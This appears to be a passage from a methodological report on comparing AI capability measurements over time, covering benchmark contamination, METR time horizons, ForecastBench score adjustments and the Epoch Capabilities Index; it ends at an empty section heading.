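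Statistical methods can choose the anchors automatically, but they require an assumption about the pattern of drift. Many, including stepwise selection, implicitly assume that plenty of items have not drifted, as *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) points out. Using the median works only if more than half the anchors have not drifted. Evaluators who doubt these assumptions need evidence from outside the anchor results.

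Reworded copies of the items are one source of such evidence. A model that has the skill should do about equally well on both wordings, while one that memorised the original should do better on it. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested this on four benchmarks, using models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Standard training on the leaked questions raised accuracy on the original wording by about 19 percentage points relative to the reworded version. Two models trained only on legitimate practice questions showed no such effect.

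Rewording can itself make items harder, so the evaluator has to subtract the drop in score seen in a clean model, one not trained on the test items. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded items. The method also failed to detect models trained on the reworded questions, though newly written equivalent items did detect them.

Xiao and Cheng then applied the method to 47 public models. The models' rankings on the original and reworded items had a correlation of 0.997, and only 3 of 188 model-benchmark combinations showed contamination beyond what other models had on both the reworded and the new items. This is reassuring about rankings, at least for the older open-weight models in the study, but much less so about comparisons over time. A leak shared by all the new models raises their scores relative to the old ones without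 changing how the new models rank against each other, and the method cannot detect contamination that every model shares. An evaluator comparing rounds therefore needs at least one reference model from before the items were published.

Simply comparing models from before and after a benchmark's release does not work well, because the later models are also more capable. In one set of 12 models, 9 of 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to be uncontaminated. In a larger set, the sign of the estimated effect on GSM8K depended on how Xiao and Cheng averaged the items.

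A web search is an easier check. *BenchMarker* (2026) searched for multiple-choice questions online and asked language models to judge whether the results showed a leak. Treating a question as leaked whenever Google returned any result worked slightly better than asking GPT-5 to judge the results, although GPT-5 could also explain its decision. A search cannot show whether a model trained on the page, but evaluators can use it to decide which anchors to examine first.

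### Deciding whether to drop an item

A DIF test shows that an item has changed for one group relative to another, but not why. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (Suk and Lyu, 2026) discusses a New York algebra question that required pupils to know how many wheels bicycles and tricycles have. A pupil still learning English might fail it despite knowing the algebra. The vocabulary would be relevant only if the test were meant to measure English. Whether to drop a drifted item likewise depends on whether the cause of the drift is part of what the evaluator wants to measure.

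| Cause | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|
| Leaked question or answer | Remove it from the comparison in both rounds |
| Training on similar questions | Test the same skill in an unfamiliar format, and keep the item if the gain carries over |
| New tool | Keep the item if the claim is about the whole system; for a claim about the model, rerun without the tool |
| Outdated fact | Correct the key for each round's date and regrade, or remove the item from both |
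| Corrected answer key | Regrade the saved answers from round 1 |

Test developers usually revise or remove items with a lot of DIF. In a comparison over time, doing this can remove real improvement from the measured gain. Suppose three anchors test arithmetic and two test geometry, and the new models have improved by an extra logit at geometry. The differences are then 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 1.7 and 1.7, and the measured gain with all five anchors is 0.7 logits. The geometry anchors look like outliers, and removing them reduces the gain to 0.3. For a test of mathematics, 0.3 is too low because it leaves out the new models' extra improvement at geometry.

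Geometry problems written after the models finished training can help distinguish real improvement from a leak. If the new models also do unusually well on these problems, they have learned something about geometry, and the old items should stay. If their advantage disappears, the old items probably leaked. Evaluators should set the rules for dropping items before they calculate the gain, or they will be tempted to drop the items that spoil the result. If the cause is still unclear, they should report the gain both with and without the suspect items.

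### Have the gains moved to harder tasks?

A large-scale version of this question is whether newer models have improved more on hard tasks than a general rise in ability would predict. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) examined it with data from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. The paper grouped the tasks by how long they take a human and compared progress before and after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. The table shows the rise in success rates in percentage points per year.

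| Time a human needs | Before | After | After, as predicted by one rising ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31.3 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 28.7 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 38.8 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 25.6 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 12.9 |

The fastest gains moved from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of up to an hour. A Rasch model with a single rising ability predicts this shift, without any new talent for long tasks. A given gain in logits adds the most percentage points to the success rate on tasks that models solve about half the time. As ability rises, success rates on short tasks approach 100% and longer tasks become the ones solved about half the time.

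The prediction is far too high for tasks of 1 to 4 minutes and too low for tasks of more than 4 hours. Still, it accounts for most of the apparent shift, even though it includes no special improvement on hard tasks.

Meng and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems that models solve without an agent harness, to test whether anything remained. Their data cover 66 models and 1,055 problems, 350 of them hard according to the contest labels. The ordinary approach would be to fit a two-parameter model with an extra term for newer models on hard problems. This fails because the extra term and the discrimination of hard problems can explain the same results. Newer models tend to have higher ability, so if hard problems discriminate more steeply, the fit already predicts that newer models will do better on them and leaves little for the extra term to explain.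 If hard problems discriminate less, the extra term grows to compensate. These combinations fit the data almost equally well, and the sign of the extra term flipped depending on the software's starting values.

Fitting the two-parameter model without the term and then looking for unexplained success on hard problems does not work either. In a simulation with a true extra gain of 0.5 logits, this procedure found only 0.016, because the fit had already explained the rest by raising the newer models' estimated abilities and changing the estimated properties of the hard problems.

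Meng and colleagues instead estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone and then froze it. For the hard problems, they fitted

logit P = αθ + c + δ × new

where θ is the frozen ability, c describes how easy the problem is, and "new" is 1 for models released since September 2024 and 0 for earlier ones. They set the discrimination α themselves and estimated δ, the extra gain on hard problems.

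| Assumed discrimination of hard problems | Extra gain in logits |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.35 |
| 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 1.00, the same as for other problems | 0.40 |
| about 1.22 | 0 |

Their main result is the gain of about 0.40 logits, which would raise a success rate of 18% to about 25%. They call it conservative because they estimated the discrimination at 0.83. But the same kind of fit also gave 0.83 in a simulation where the true value was 1. The true discrimination could therefore be close to 1, and 0.40 may be closer to a best guess than a lower limit.

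The extra gain is also a small part of the total. Older models solved 3.8% of hard problems per attempt and newer ones 27.6%, a difference of more than 2 logits, most of which comes from the general rise in ability. Giving the older models ten attempts did not close the gap, since they still solved only 7.0%.

A Mantel–Haenszel comparison, which does not assume a particular curve, found an effect in the same direction. Among models that did similarly well on the easier problems, newer models had 1.84 times the odds of older ones of solving a hard problem. Only the weaker newer models could be matched with older ones, so the comparison provides little evidence about the strongest newer models.

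The 95% interval for the main estimate runs from 0.16 to 0.67 when Meng and colleagues resample problems, and from 0.09 to 0.60 when they resample models. When they resample whole families of models, the interval includes zero. Much of the effect comes from OpenAI's models. Excluding them lowers the estimate from 0.45 to 0.15, before a small correction for bias. Meng and colleagues also tried many versions of the analysis before settling on this one. There is fairly good evidence of an extra gain among the models they tested, but only weak evidence that it would appear in a new developer's models. The evidence also comes only from programming contests, and some of the models, such as Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini, are far behind those on sale now.

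An evaluator who used the easy and medium problems as anchors might well have flagged the hard ones as drifted and removed them. The evaluator would still have measured the overall rise in ability but missed the extra gain on the hard problems.

### Why agent data cannot separate the model from the harness

Progress on METR's tasks of over four hours was also about 8 percentage points a year faster than a single rising ability predicts. Meng and colleagues do not attribute the extra progress to the models, because newer models almost always ran in newer harnesses. When they kept only results from a single harness used in both periods, only one newer model had results on the longest tasks, and it was not a reasoning model. SWE-bench Verified has the same problem, and its extra gain of 2.3 points a year was not statistically significant.

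Suppose an old model in an old harness solves 30% of the hard tasks, and a new model in a new harness solves 50%. If these are the only results, the 20-point gain could come from the model, the harness or both. To tell which, the evaluator also needs to test the old model in the new harness and the new model in the old harness.

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 42% (usually missing) |
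| New model | 45% (usually missing) | 50% |

With these figures, the new model adds 15 points in the old harness but only 8 in the new one. The model's effect depends on the harness, just as it depended on the mix of tasks in the two-mix example. More data of the usual kind would only make the estimates of 30% and 50% more precise.

Evaluators can still fill in the missing results for open-weight models, but developers have withdrawn many of the strongest models from before September 2024. Benchmarks without a harness avoid the problem only if they include enough older models. Meng and colleagues tried to repeat their analysis on five mathematics contests from 2025, but each had results for at most two models from before September 2024.

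## Scoring rounds in which no task repeats

Some tests need new tasks in every round. A forecasting question can't be reused once the event has happened, because later models can learn the outcome from their training data or a web search. Without anchor items, the evaluator needs another way to estimate how hard the new tasks are. These estimates commonly come from four sources, each of which relies on something staying the same between rounds.

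| Source of difficulty | How the evaluator gets it | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Other participants' results | Compare their scores on the old and new tasks | The ability of the participants who connect the rounds |
| Human completion time | Time skilled people on each task | The relationship between human time and difficulty for AI |
| Human labels | Ask experts to rate each task | The experts' standards |
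| The task's text | Train a model on older tasks of known difficulty | The relationship between wording and difficulty |

### Adjusting forecasting scores

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, a benchmark in which participants estimate the probabilities of future events. FRI sets 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Software generates half of them, the dataset questions, from sources such as share prices and Wikipedia. One example is whether a swimmer will still hold a world record in a month. The other half, the market questions, come from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. Most participants are language models, but 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, answered one set of questions in July 2024.

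The benchmark uses the Brier score, which is the squared error of a forecast:

b = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Average Brier scores from different rounds are not comparable, because everyone scores well when most of the outcomes are nearly certain. FRI therefore adjusts them for difficulty, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* For dataset questions, it fits a model with one effect per forecaster and one per question:

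b_ij = α_i + γ_j + ε_ij

Forecaster i's score on question j is the forecaster's usual error α_i, plus the question's difficulty γ_j, plus chance. The forecaster's adjusted score is the average of their scores after subtracting γ_j from each. In this invented example, people answered only the first two questions and the new model only the last two.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Average | Adjusted average |
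|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.04 | 0.12 | | | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Old model | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| New model | | | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Question effect | −0.09 | −0.01 | −0.02 | +0.12 | | |

The new model's plain average is 0.11 below the people's. But the old model scored 0.10 lower on the last two questions than on the first two, so the last two were harder. After adjustment for that difference, the new model is only 0.01 behind.

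This comparison depends entirely on the old model, and old models tend to get worse at forecasting because their knowledge of the world becomes outdated, even though their weights stay the same. Suppose that outdated knowledge added 0.03 to the old model's errors on Q3 and Q4. Those questions would then look harder than they are, and the new model would actually be 0.04 behind the people. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's published data, reports that FRI limits this problem by leaving models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

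In FRI's simulations, the adjusted score's ranking of forecasters correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the plain Brier score's. This supports the method, though real forecasters may differ from simulated ones in ways that affect how well it works.

### The market price as a measure of difficulty

On its main leaderboard, Tournament, FRI measures the difficulty of a market question by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price implied a 70% chance and the event happened, the market's squared error is 0.09. A forecaster who said 80% has a squared error of 0.04, so their adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the forecast was better than the market's.

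Every market question has a price, so this method does not need a chain of models that answered in several rounds. FRI told Dominus that the price is a suitable reference because Tournament entrants can use tools and extra context. But the method assumes that the market's accuracy stays constant, so if traders became more accurate between rounds, a forecaster with unchanged skill would appear to get worse.

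Subtracting the market's whole error also assumes that when a question is harder, forecasters' error rises by as much as the market's. Dominus checked this on 423,396 forecasts and found that when the market's error rose by 0.10, the average forecaster's rose by only about 0.067. A round with many uncertain questions therefore makes the average forecaster look better relative to the market. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their score by only 0.0006.

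### Why the Brier Index can fall without any change in forecasts

In March 2026, FRI began reporting results on a scale that is easier to read:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

On the index, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50. A Brier score of 0.09 becomes an index of 70, which does not mean that 70% of the forecasts were right. The conversion keeps forecasters in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. Lowering the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.24 adds 1 point, while lowering it from 0.05 to 0.04 adds 2.4. A trend that is straight in one score is therefore curved in the other. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds report in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that switching to the index, with no new evidence, moved the projected date at which AI would match superforecasters from March to May 2027.

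Comparing index values from different dates is riskier because FRI adds the market's average error over all resolved questions before converting an adjusted market score, and that average changes as questions resolve. Dominus found that it rose by 37% between April and August 2026.

| Market questions | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Market's average error | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
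| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Best AI system's index | 75.8 | 76.6 |

The superforecasters made no new forecasts, but their index fell by 4.7 points because the average error used to calculate it changed. The same change hid most of the progress in AI. The best system's index rose by only 0.8 points between the two dates, but the April leader would have scored about 71.8 with August's average error, so the best AI result rose by about 4.8 points on a constant scale. An evaluator comparing dates should use the adjusted scores or convert both dates' scores with the same average.

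### What forecasters gain from seeing the price

Forecasters can often see the market price before they answer. FRI includes it in the prompts for its own Tournament runs, and the superforecasters had it too. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Copying the price is a good strategy because markets are usually accurate, but it shows little about a model's own judgement.

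Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by copying the market price in the prompt. FRI records that price ten days before forecasts are due, so it is slightly less accurate than the price used to measure difficulty. In August 2026, copying it would have scored 70.9 on the Brier Index, and three-quarters of the leaderboard's 273 entries scored no higher. In a wider set of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for multiple comparisons.

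The superforecasters and the best AI system, from the company Cassi AI, did beat the market in separate tests without that correction. Dominus justifies the separate tests on the grounds that FRI and its critics had singled out both before the analysis. This is reasonable, though FRI had singled out Cassi's system because it scored highly on much the same data.

FRI has also run its own models on the same questions with and without the price. Seeing the price raised their typical index from 51.5 to 68.1. A forecasting system could therefore gain about 17 points between rounds just by getting access to prices, though it would still score lower than if it had copied them.

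*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a forecasting group, reaches a similar conclusion about language models. Across 25 ForecastBench rounds, the information frontier models added to the market price stayed near zero. Superforecasters added far more in the one round that included them.

FRI itself reported the copying and created a second leaderboard, Baseline, for models without tools or market prices. There, models improved on market questions by 0.036 Brier points a year, compared with 0.015 on the Tournament leaderboard. This suggests that models' own forecasting was improving quickly and that copying hid some of the progress. But FRI told Dominus that it plans to retire Baseline, which would make it harder to separate models' own forecasting from copying.

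### The comparison with superforecasters

In July 2026, FRI reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For Cassi's system, a test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41. The test therefore did not detect a difference, but it could have missed a real one because there were too few questions. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August, and they counted for half of the overall score, as much as 521 dataset questions.

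Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, it objects that the superforecasters answered one set of questions in mid-2024, while newer models answer entirely different ones. It also says that AI developers know where the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them, and that the superforecasters had to answer many questions in little time and without the teams in which they usually do better. In a reply to the July announcement, *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment adds that nobody has shown whether the leading systems forecast independently or mostly combine market prices.

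FRI had already conceded part of this in its announcement, warning that the statistical extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. FRI also planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. If people and models answer the same questions, the comparison no longer depends on the difficulty adjustment, but it could still understate superforecasters' ability if they again work alone and in a hurry.

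Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but its main objection is sound. The comparison relies on a chain of intermediate models for dataset questions, and it assumes for market questions that markets were as hard to beat in 2026 as in 2024. The evidence that AI systems have become much better at these questions is stronger than the evidence that they have caught up with superforecasters.

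### Head-to-head ratings

Another way to deal with changing difficulty is to compare two participants on the same task. Some chatbot leaderboards show a person two models' answers to one prompt and ask which is better. Suppose the quality of model A's answer depends on its ability minus the prompt's difficulty, r_A − d, and the quality of model B's answer on r_B − d. The difficulty is the same for both, so it drops out of the difference:

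logit P(A beats B) = r_A − r_B

If model A's rating is 0.4 logits higher than model B's, A should win about 60% of the votes, whether the prompt is easy or hard. This holds only if difficulty affects both models equally. On a very easy prompt, both answers may be fine, and the votes will split almost evenly. Harder prompts in the next round could widen the rating gap between two models that have not changed.

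Because of the identification problem, votes between current models cannot show whether all of them have improved. Suppose a leaderboard keeps the average rating at zero, and three models have ratings of 0.4, 0 and −0.4. A new model then joins, rated 0.8 above the leader. This raises the average to 0.3, so the leaderboard subtracts 0.3 from every rating, and the three old models fall to 0.1, −0.3 and −0.7 without having changed. Fixing one reference model's rating solves this problem, as long as the model stays available and voters judge it as before.

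Voters' tastes may change too. If later voters care more about formatting, a model with tidy answers will rise in the rankings even if its answers are no more accurate. The evaluator can check for this the same way as for a new grader, by having the new voters judge pairs of saved answers from the first round.

Metaculus uses head-to-head scores to compare AI forecasting bots with its professional forecasters, or Pros, who answer new questions each season. A score of zero means the bot team and the Pros did equally well. Wilson (2026) reports the scores in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

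| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The bots have nearly caught up, and these scores do not depend on people's forecasts from two years ago. The summer gap and the change since spring could both easily be due to chance. The gap has narrowed since 2025, probably mostly because the bots improved, but weaker Pros, or questions on which good and bad forecasters do about equally well, would also narrow it.

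### Human completion time as difficulty

A difficulty measure based on people does not depend on which AI systems are available. The research group METR, whose data Meng and colleagues reanalysed by difficulty band, uses the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. Its main measure of a model, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. METR's tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

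METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, a logistic curve for each model:

logit P = β(log h − log t)

Here t is the human completion time, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the item response models above, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. For a model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, the curve gives these chances:

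| Human completion time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 70% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 30% |

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR has given most models the same tasks, but its method estimates each model's horizon separately, so in principle it could compare two models that had no tasks in common.

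METR gets most completion times by paying skilled people to attempt the tasks and averaging the times of the successful attempts. These people receive roughly the same instructions as the AI agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is therefore one that would take a new hire two hours, and someone who knows the project might finish it faster. When METR has no reliable completion time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

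### How well human time predicts difficulty for AI

Two tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A new set of tasks with the same human times could therefore be much easier or harder for it.

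*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard METR's 228 tasks are for AI. Tasks that take humans longer were clearly harder across the whole set, but difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted estimated ability on a matching scale, the trend was almost identical to METR's. METR's curve may therefore be a good guide to progress in ability even where the horizons it gives in minutes are misleading.

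Human time can also be a poor predictor of AI success outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier studies that found this for video understanding and for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

The times are also imprecise. METR found that about 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes all tasks look 30% too short lowers every horizon by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the growth rate. Errors that grow with task length do distort it. For example, if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, those tasks would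 look too short and progress would look slower than it was.

Horizon estimates are least reliable when they approach the length of the longest tasks in the set. METR reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but only about 7 hours when it left out the publicly available tasks. Most of the difference came from a handful of long research tasks. When METR altered the results so that the model solved every task under 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The model's occasional failures on short tasks had flattened the fitted success curve, which kept it above 50% for longer tasks. Using the same slope for all models reduces this problem, and it also predicted unseen results better.

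### METR's update of November 2026

By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

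Longer tasks give the strongest models room to improve, but their estimated times add uncertainty. If these estimates are as accurate as METR's earlier ones, a task that METR estimates at 100 hours has about an 80% chance of taking between 25 and 400 hours. Independent errors partly cancel over many tasks, but a shared tendency to overestimate long tasks would not, and it would make progress look faster just as models reached the new tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that difficulty for AI may not rise with the time people need on longer tasks as it did on shorter ones.

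An evaluator can check for such a break by running the same models on both the old and new tasks. If the new tasks are much easier for the models than similar old tasks that take humans the same amount of time, the two sets do not share a scale.

### Labels and predictions from text

Experts can label tasks as easy, medium or hard much faster than people can complete them. These labels help keep the mix of tasks similar from round to round, but they are a weak basis for measuring progress. Each label covers a wide range of difficulty, and standards may change. Because models have improved, someone writing test questions in 2026 may call a problem "medium" that would have been "hard" in 2024. If models then solve as many "medium" problems as before, the scores won't show that improvement. A change in standards would be revealed if the same experts rated a mix of old and new tasks without knowing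 which were which.

Difficulty labels also usually describe how hard a task is for people rather than for AI. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a language model's estimates of how long tasks take people, notes that when two tasks take people equally long, AI may have a huge advantage on one of them.

The option that takes the least work is to predict a question's difficulty from its text. Exam boards usually include new questions in live exams without scoring them, then estimate difficulty from the responses. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) points out that this practice lengthens exams and may leak questions. Text-based predictions avoid both problems, but they have had limited success on medical exam questions, according to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026). To find better clues, that paper has language models judge how hard a question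 is or try to answer it.

*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) describes a model trained to predict the difficulty of AI benchmark questions from their content. In tests on 22 benchmarks and 172 language models, this approach was more reliable and more efficient than common practice. The paper also describes a generator trained to write questions at a requested difficulty, which could supply new questions for adaptive tests.

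Comparing rounds is a harder test of predicted difficulty. Suppose the new questions are one logit harder than the old ones, but their predicted difficulty is only half a logit higher. A model with the same ability in both rounds will then seem to have lost half a logit. Adding questions will not remove this error, because the new questions share it. The evaluator can estimate the error by running a few reference models on a sample of the new questions and comparing measured difficulty with predicted difficulty.

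The difficulty of a forecasting question also can't be fully judged from its text, because it depends partly on what happens later. The text may show that an event is unlikely, but if the event happens anyway, almost every forecaster will get a bad score.

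## Putting many benchmarks on one capability scale

Forecasting questions and timed software tasks each measure one kind of work, and single benchmarks saturate, often within a year or two. To track progress for longer and across more kinds of work, evaluators combine many benchmarks into one scale. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI updates as new results come in. The index treats a benchmark much as item response theory treats a single test question.

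### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The index predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. These correspond to ability, difficulty and discrimination in the two-parameter model. The slope depends on how widely the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model that improves past that level soon solves most of them, so the slope is steep.

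Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. The two have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
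| Capability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the capability scale gains 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. The same 10-point rise in capability accounts for both gains, so the larger gain on ARC-AGI doesn't mean the model improved more at puzzles than at machine learning. ARC-AGI is better at separating models near 145, while WeirdML stays informative over a range more than twice as wide.

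Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once with a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each number. For each model, it reports the average and a 90% interval. The fit uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or the computing power used to train the models, so the method doesn't force capability to rise over time.

The fit also allows for chance variation in scores, which it assumes is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, it is 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. But the curve flattens faster than the noise shrinks, so a score near the top reveals less about capability. With that amount of noise, a single score would locate a model to within these standard errors:

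| Expected score | Error in capability points, WeirdML | Error in capability points, ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 8.3 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 25 | 9.6 |

Scores between 0.1 and 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, are the most informative, so Epoch includes a model only if it has at least four scores in that range. Epoch also keeps these models' more extreme scores.

Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale's zero point and unit. Those two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them. For example, in the data for Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scores 154.0 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which is about a third as wide as the 20 points between the two fixed scores.

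A model's index score can change without any new results for that model. Suppose new data show that GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a quarter larger than Epoch had estimated. Epoch fixes that lead at 20 points, so all other distances on the index shrink by a fifth, and a model at 160, 10 points above GPT-5, drops to 158. An evaluator who compares two models should therefore take both scores from the same fit.

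### Connecting models that share no benchmark

The index grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths of the table was empty. Many pairs of models had no benchmark in common, so the fit compared them through other models' scores.

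Here is a small example, in which both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1.

| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | |
| Bridge model | 73% | 27% |
| New model | | 62% |

On benchmark X, the bridge model is 1 logit ahead of the old model. At a slope of 0.1, this equals 10 capability points. On benchmark Y, the new model is about 1.5 logits ahead of the bridge model, or about 15 points. The new model is therefore about 25 points above the old one, although no benchmark has scores for both.

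With only one bridge model, any error in its scores carries over in full to the result. If the bridge model should have scored 38% on benchmark Y but a bad harness lowered its score, the new model's lead over the old one is really about 20 points. Adding more old models to X or more new models to Y would not reveal the error. With ten bridge models, an error of that size in one of them would move the average by only half a point.

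The slopes also add error, because the fit estimates them from the same scores. If the slope of benchmark Y were 0.15 instead of 0.1, the new model would be 10 points above the bridge model instead of 15. The slope estimate is poor for a benchmark that few models have been tested on. Ho and colleagues also think their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost all models so far have scored near the bottom, where the curve is nearly flat.

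Bridge models with unusual strengths cause a bias that more data of the same kind will not remove. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. If Claude models were the only bridge to a new coding benchmark, the fit would underestimate that benchmark's difficulty, and therefore underestimate the capability of other developers' models based on their scores on it.

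Epoch ran some of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, but it took other scores from outside sources, which often used different harnesses for different models.

Anthropic uses its own version of the index, which it calls an "internal fork of ECI" in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026). METR and others call it AECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link this data to Epoch's public data, so a score of 155 on Anthropic's version is not the same as 155 on Epoch's.

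### Testing for faster progress

A common scale lets evaluators test whether progress has sped up. They plot the capability of frontier models, meaning those that beat all earlier models when released, against release date. They then fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint and divide the slope after it by the slope before it. The choice of anchors does not affect this ratio, because stretching the scale multiplies both slopes by the same amount.

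Ho and colleagues tried the test on simulated data. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months if all models sped up. But when the simulated rate stayed constant, the test gave a false positive 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If an evaluator initially thinks there is a 20% chance of an acceleration, a positive result raises that chance only to about 40%, even if the test never misses a real one. Ho and colleagues recommend using the test to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

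On real data, the test placed the breakpoint in April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and by 0.689 after it, on a scale where GPT-5 is about one unit above GPT-4. The ratio of the two rates, 1.95, was slightly below the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues used in their simulations.

Epoch AI later reported a similar acceleration of 90% in its index, also in April 2024, and one of 40% in METR's time horizons, in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* used a different method. It fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, the logarithm of the time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Epoch attributes the change to reasoning models. The three measures are not independent,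 because they partly track the same models, but together they make a real acceleration in 2024 much more likely than the breakpoint test does alone. The size of the acceleration is less certain, since it was more than twice as large in Epoch's index as in METR's time horizons.

### What the developers concluded

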